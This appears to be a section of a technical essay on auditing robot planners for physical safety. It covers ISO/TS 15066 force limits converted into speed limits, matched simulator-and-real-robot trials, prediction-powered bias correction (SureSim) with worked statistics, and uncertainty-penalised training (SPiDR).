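Published limits on robot contact with people can help define a violation. ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its installation for a particular job. The current edition of Part 2 (ISO, 2025) includes most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

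The standard includes two approaches that an auditor could turn into a cost rule. One is speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot has to stay far enough from a person to stop before they touch. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot takes half a second to react and stop, moving 0.2 metres in that time. The distance between them has to be at least 1 metre, plus a margin for measurement error. Motion capture can check this rule without contact.

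Under power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but the force and pressure must stay below limits for the part of the body involved. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition of the safety requirements with the old one. The limits cover 29 body regions and appear in an annex that is formally only informative, although the binding text refers to it. A new clause requires the company that installs the robot to measure forces and pressures during contact.

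*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists force limits for sustained contact, including 65 newtons for the face and 140 newtons for the chest or the hands and fingers. Brief impacts have higher limits. In *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), for example, the limit is 280 newtons for the first half second of a collision and 140 newtons after that.

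#### From a force limit to a speed limit

An auditor can check whether a robot exceeds these limits without letting it hit people, either by measuring the force with an instrument that imitates the stiffness of a body part or by calculating it from the robot's speed before contact.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, explain the calculation. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed, at which point the two masses move at the same speed and the spring has stored the kinetic energy they lost. Setting that energy equal to what the spring holds at the force limit gives the highest safe speed:

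v_max = F_max × √( (m_R + m_H) / (k × m_R × m_H) )

Here F_max is the force limit, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_R and m_H are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. ISO/TS 15066 estimates m_R as the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts. An arm with 8 kilograms of moving parts and a 1-kilogram payload has an effective mass of 5 kilograms.

With the specification's values for a hand (0.6 kilograms and 75 newtons per millimetre), this arm could hit a free hand at up to about 1.4 metres per second without exceeding a limit of 280 newtons. A hand trapped against a table can't move away, so Zanella and colleagues recommend treating a trapped body part as having infinite mass. With that mass and the sustained limit of 140 newtons, the highest safe speed is only about 0.23 metres per second. A cost rule based on speed therefore also has to account for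 where the hand could get trapped.

A simulator can apply this rule at every step, and the auditor can apply it to measured speeds on the real robot. The simulator can also improve on the simple estimate of m_R. The real effective mass depends on the arm's pose and the direction of impact, and Zanella and colleagues warn that the simple estimate is too low in some poses, which makes the calculated speed limit too high.

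#### Weaknesses of the limits as a definition of harm

The ISO/TS 15066 limits are based on pain, not injury. According to Zanella and colleagues, they come largely from a study in which researchers pressed slowly on 100 healthy adults until they began to feel pain. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* reports a later experiment in which pain began at forces below the limits, but the most that people could bear was above them. A contact within the limits could therefore hurt, and one slightly over them might cause no injury.

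The auditor should measure pressure as well as force, particularly if the robot carries tools. The same force does more harm through a screwdriver than through a padded gripper because it acts on a smaller area. When pressure is the limiting factor, halving the contact area halves the permitted speed.

The specification can be ambiguous about which limit applies. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022) points out that a robot might trap a hand briefly and then pull back. This contact is brief in duration but sustained under the definition based on whether the body part was free to move. A peak of 200 newtons would be within the hand's limit for brief contact but over its limit for sustained contact. The auditor should choose an interpretation before the trials start.

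ISO/PAS 5672 (ISO, 2023) describes how to measure contact forces and pressures in industrial and professional service settings. According to its summary, the document does not cover friction, shearing, falls, or electrical and chemical hazards, among other topics.

ISO 10218-2 also has a narrow scope. It covers workplaces where the public has little or no access, and excludes household robots and service robots that the public can approach (ISO, 2025). It also excludes the hazards of movement when an arm is on a mobile platform. An auditor could still borrow its contact limits for a home robot, but meeting them wouldn't show that the robot complies with the standard. Even in a factory, testing the planner alone can't show compliance, because the standard applies to the whole installation, including its tools and workpieces. The auditor still has to write the rules for damage such as a broken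 vase or a wet motor.

### Running matched trials

A matched trial runs the same scenario once in the simulator and once on the real robot. The auditor writes down the range of layouts, objects and lighting that the robot will encounter, draws scenarios from it at random, and runs them all in the simulator. The auditor then runs a random subset on the real robot. As in simulation, the auditor needs to report results separately for scenarios chosen because they look dangerous.

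#### Making the pairs match

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* describes how much work this takes for a robot arm. The researchers aligned the simulated robot and cameras with the real ones, copied the table's texture, and scanned the background. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph. They used the same random seed for the policy in simulation and on the real robot. Because an object is never in exactly the planned position, they ran 20 simulated trials for each real starting position, with the simulated positions spread over a 2-centimetre square around it, and averaged the results.

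They adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. This could be a mistake in a safety audit, since it might remove a failure that the real lighting causes. It would be safer to adjust the lighting until the simulated images match real ones, and to do so before looking at any violations.

#### Comparing the cost gaps

Matching violation rates can be misleading. If violations occur in 5 of 100 scenarios in the simulator and in 5 different ones on the real robot, the rates are identical even though the simulator predicted none of the real failures. The auditor therefore needs to compare individual trials, including their predicted costs.

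One way is to take a plan that the planner chose on the real robot and run all of it, without replanning, on the robot and in the simulator. The cost gap on the robot then splits into two parts:

measured cost − predicted cost = (measured cost − simulated cost) + (simulated cost − predicted cost)

Suppose the planner predicted a cost of 0, the simulator recorded 3, and the sensors on the real robot recorded 5. The gap between the predicted cost and the cost recorded on the robot is 5, of which the simulator exposed 3 and missed 2. If the simulator had recorded 0, it would have missed the whole gap.

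The auditor should also repeat a few real trials from the same starting setup, because small differences in placement or lighting can change the outcome. If a plan hits the vase in two of five repeats, a disagreement between one simulated trial and one real trial is weak evidence that the simulator is wrong.

Each scenario also needs a closed-loop run in both settings. The simulated and real cameras produce different images, so the planner may choose a different route in each.

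#### Starting gently

Early trials should use foam obstacles, empty cups and low speeds. A reasonable starting speed is 250 millimetres per second, the maximum that ISO 10218-2 sets for its reduced-speed function. Foam weighs less than glass and slides differently, so the simulated obstacles should have the properties of foam.

Results at low speed may not hold at high speed. With the same braking force, stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, so a robot that stops within 2 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second needs about 32 centimetres at 1 metre per second. The auditor should raise the speed in steps and check the cost gap at each step before going faster.

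The robot also needs a stop that is independent of the planner. This could be a separate controller that brakes when the robot crosses a boundary or exceeds a force limit, along with a manual stop button. The controller shouldn't depend on the planner's camera or world model, because an error in either could then cause a collision and also prevent the stop.

When an emergency stop ends a trial, nobody knows whether the robot would have violated a constraint, so the auditor shouldn't count the trial as safe. If 2 of 100 trials have violations and another 5 are stopped, the violation rate without the stops could have been anywhere from 2% to 7%. Replaying the stopped trials in the simulator can suggest which were dangerous, but the auditor should still publish both ends of that range.

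### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

Suppose a simulator finds violations in 1% of 10,000 trials. If the simulator is biased, running another million trials will give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of matched trials to estimate the bias and remove it. The robot-arm researchers applied it in a method called SureSim:

estimated real rate = simulated rate + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

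Each result is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The correction works if the matched scenarios are a random sample of the same kinds of scenarios the auditor simulated.

#### A worked example

The auditor runs 100 matched pairs of real and simulated runs. The real robot has four violations. The simulator records one of these and no others, so the results differ in three pairs, an average difference of 3 percentage points. Adding this to the simulator's 1% violation rate gives an estimated real rate of 4%.

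The uncertainty comes almost entirely from the pairs. Three of the differences are 1 and the other 97 are 0, so their variance is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. The standard error of the estimate is:

√( 0.0291/100 + 0.0099/10,000 ) ≈ 1.7%

The first term comes from the pairs and the second from the 10,000 simulated trials, which add almost nothing to the uncertainty. A rough 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is 0.7% to 7.3%.

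The 100 real trials alone would also have given an estimate of 4%, with an interval of 0.2% to 7.8% by the same method. So 10,000 simulated trials made the interval only about 13% narrower. About 31 more real trials would have narrowed it as much, so the simulation may be worthwhile if each real trial takes ten minutes.

The improvement depends on how well the simulator predicts individual outcomes:

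| Simulated results in the 100 pairs | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the four real violations, no false alarms | 2% | 0% to 4% |
| One of the four, no false alarms | 4% | 0.7% to 7.3% |
| One of the four, plus one false alarm | 3% | 0% to 6.9% |
| None of the four, no false alarms | 5% | 1.1% to 8.9% |

The top row has a lower estimate because the pairs contain three simulated violations when only one would be expected. This suggests that the real trials happened to use harder scenarios than usual, and the method corrects for that. In the third row, a single false alarm makes the variance of the differences slightly larger than that of the real results, so the simulator no longer helps.

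These intervals use a bell-curve approximation, which is poor with so few violations. An exact interval for 4 violations in 100 real trials runs from about 1.1% to 9.9%, so the true violation rate could be higher than the approximate interval indicates. SureSim uses a method that remains valid with small samples.

The approximation fails completely if neither the simulator nor the robot has a violation in any pair, because every difference is then zero and the formula gives zero uncertainty for the correction. But 100 real trials without a violation can only rule out a violation rate above about 3%. The simulator can't lower that bound by itself, since it might miss every kind of violation that the robot encounters.

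#### What SureSim saved in practice

SureSim first tested how well a policy trained to put a tomato on a plate handled other objects. With 60 matched objects and 700 additional simulated ones, SureSim narrowed the average 90% interval for the policy's score from 0.187 to 0.16. By the paper's measure of hardware trials saved, real trials alone would have needed over 25% more effort to do as well. The correlation between real and simulated scores was about 0.7.

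SureSim was then tested on π₀, a general-purpose robot policy. In one set of trials, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.59, and SureSim reduced the number of real trials needed by more than 20%. In an easier set, the correlation was about −0.05, and SureSim didn't reduce the number. The robot's average score there was 98%, which left little variation for the simulator to predict. The real scores had a variance of 0.014, lower than the 0.029 variance of the differences between real and simulated scores.

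That last case is most like a safety audit, where nearly every trial ends without a violation. An auditor should therefore compare these two variances on a small batch of pairs before running a large simulation.

The savings also levelled off, at about 500 additional simulated trials for π₀ with the moderate correlation. The simulated objects weren't a random sample from the same collection as the real ones. The researchers had about 120 real objects and took most of the additional object models from a separate library, so the statistical guarantee depends on the two collections being similar enough.

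SureSim can also use scores between 0 and 1 instead of yes-or-no results. When violations are rare, the auditor could score how close the robot came to an obstacle or how near a contact force was to its limit. Every trial then provides some information, but the result estimates the average safety margin, not the violation rate.

### Does a constraint met in simulation hold on the robot?

As and colleagues tested this directly by training policies in simulation under a limit on average cost, then running them on the Go1 and the race car without further training. Their baseline was domain randomisation, the usual way to prepare a policy for a real robot. It trains the policy on many versions of a simulator that differ in physical properties, such as friction or motor strength.

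On both robots, the policies trained with domain randomisation met the cost limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it in reality. One reason is that the method averages costs over the simulated versions, so low costs in some can offset high costs in the version closest to the real robot.

Their own method, SPiDR, raises the cost wherever the simulators disagree:

training cost = c(s, a) + λ × v(s, a)

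Here c is the ordinary cost of taking action a in state s, and v measures how much the simulators' predictions of the next state vary. λ sets the size of the penalty. The policy learns to avoid movements whose outcome depends heavily on details the simulators may have wrong, such as a sharp turn near an obstacle.

Policies trained this way stayed within the limit on both real robots. On the Go1, they performed about as well as policies trained with domain randomisation. On the car, they did better because those policies often drove too fast and overshot the target.

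Simpler precautions were less effective. Training the car with a cost limit of zero reduced its real cost, but not enough, partly because the training algorithm couldn't find a policy that met such a strict limit. In a simulated version of the task, domain randomisation still exceeded the limit when the range of throttle settings was made four times as wide.

This is encouraging, but the tests were small. As and colleagues ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1, and the car always started from roughly the same place. The results also depend on λ. They recommend starting with a large value and lowering it during real trials until the cost approaches the limit, so getting the best performance still requires some testing on the robot.

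SPiDR can also miss a problem that none of its simulators includes, just as the ensemble of learned models missed Cao and Bansal's slippery patch.

These experiments used trained policies rather than planners with learned world models, so they provide no evidence on whether predicted costs stay accurate on a real robot. Cao and Bansal's 480 hardware runs don't provide any either, because they compared safety filters with one another. Without real trials, though, the domain randomisation result is still a good reason to doubt that a planner's low simulated cost will carry over.

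### How well simulated rankings match real ones

Simulators have been better at ranking policies than at predicting exactly how they will perform. According to the review of earlier work in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, a test environment called SIMPLER ranked several robot policies in the same order as real trials. SIMPLER adjusts its physics to match the real robot and edits its images to look more like real ones. Other studies in the review found good agreement between simulation and real trials when comparing different policies, or the same policy under different conditions.

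This is consistent with the correlation of −0.05 in the easy π₀ trials. A ranking compares averages over many trials, so it can be right even if the simulator can't predict which trials will fail. Agreement is also easier when the policies differ a lot. If two planners had violation rates of 1% and 2%, it would take thousands of real trials of each to establish which is safer, so a few dozen couldn't show whether the simulator had ranked them correctly.

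As with the video models, the evidence mostly concerns task performance, not safety. An auditor could check the safety ranking by running one planner at several cost limits, from very strict to very loose, both in the simulator and on the real robot with foam obstacles. If looser limits reduce clearance in both, the simulator at least predicts the direction of the effect correctly.

### Failures that the simulator leaves out

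The failures that matter most may be the ones nobody thought to simulate, such as glare from a window, a worn brake or a child running into the room. Good evidence supports this concern. The policies trained with domain randomisation passed in simulation and failed on both robots. Oefinger and colleagues also cite research showing that a simulator's accuracy affects which failures a safety test finds.

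The usual argument for testing in simulation first is that failures there are useful evidence about real robots. Simulated sensors are often cleaner than real ones, and simulated motors usually execute commands accurately. If a planner predicts that a plan is safe under those conditions and the robot hits a pillar, there is little reason to trust its predictions in a busy warehouse. The simulated test takes some computing time but doesn't damage real equipment.

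Whether a simulated failure is good evidence against the planner depends partly on where the planner learned its world model. If it learned from the simulator's own data, the failure is hard to blame on unfamiliar graphics. If it learned from real video, the graphics might have caused the error. The auditor can check by recreating some of the simulated failures on the real robot with foam objects. If 15 of 20 recur, most of the failures found in simulation are worth acting on. If only 2 recur, the simulator needs improvement before its results are strong evidence against the planner.

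The objection and the reply can both be right, because the objection is about planners that pass and the reply is about planners that fail. If a planner does badly in a reasonably accurate simulator, that is enough reason to keep it off the robot. A good result justifies slow trials with foam obstacles and a working emergency stop, but not normal operation around people.

Matched trials also give some idea of how much the simulator leaves out. In the worked example, it missed three of the four real violations. Four cases are too few to estimate the missed share precisely, since it could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%, but the auditor can investigate each one. If glare caused one of the three missed violations, the auditor can add glare to the simulator and rerun the other 10,000 scenarios.
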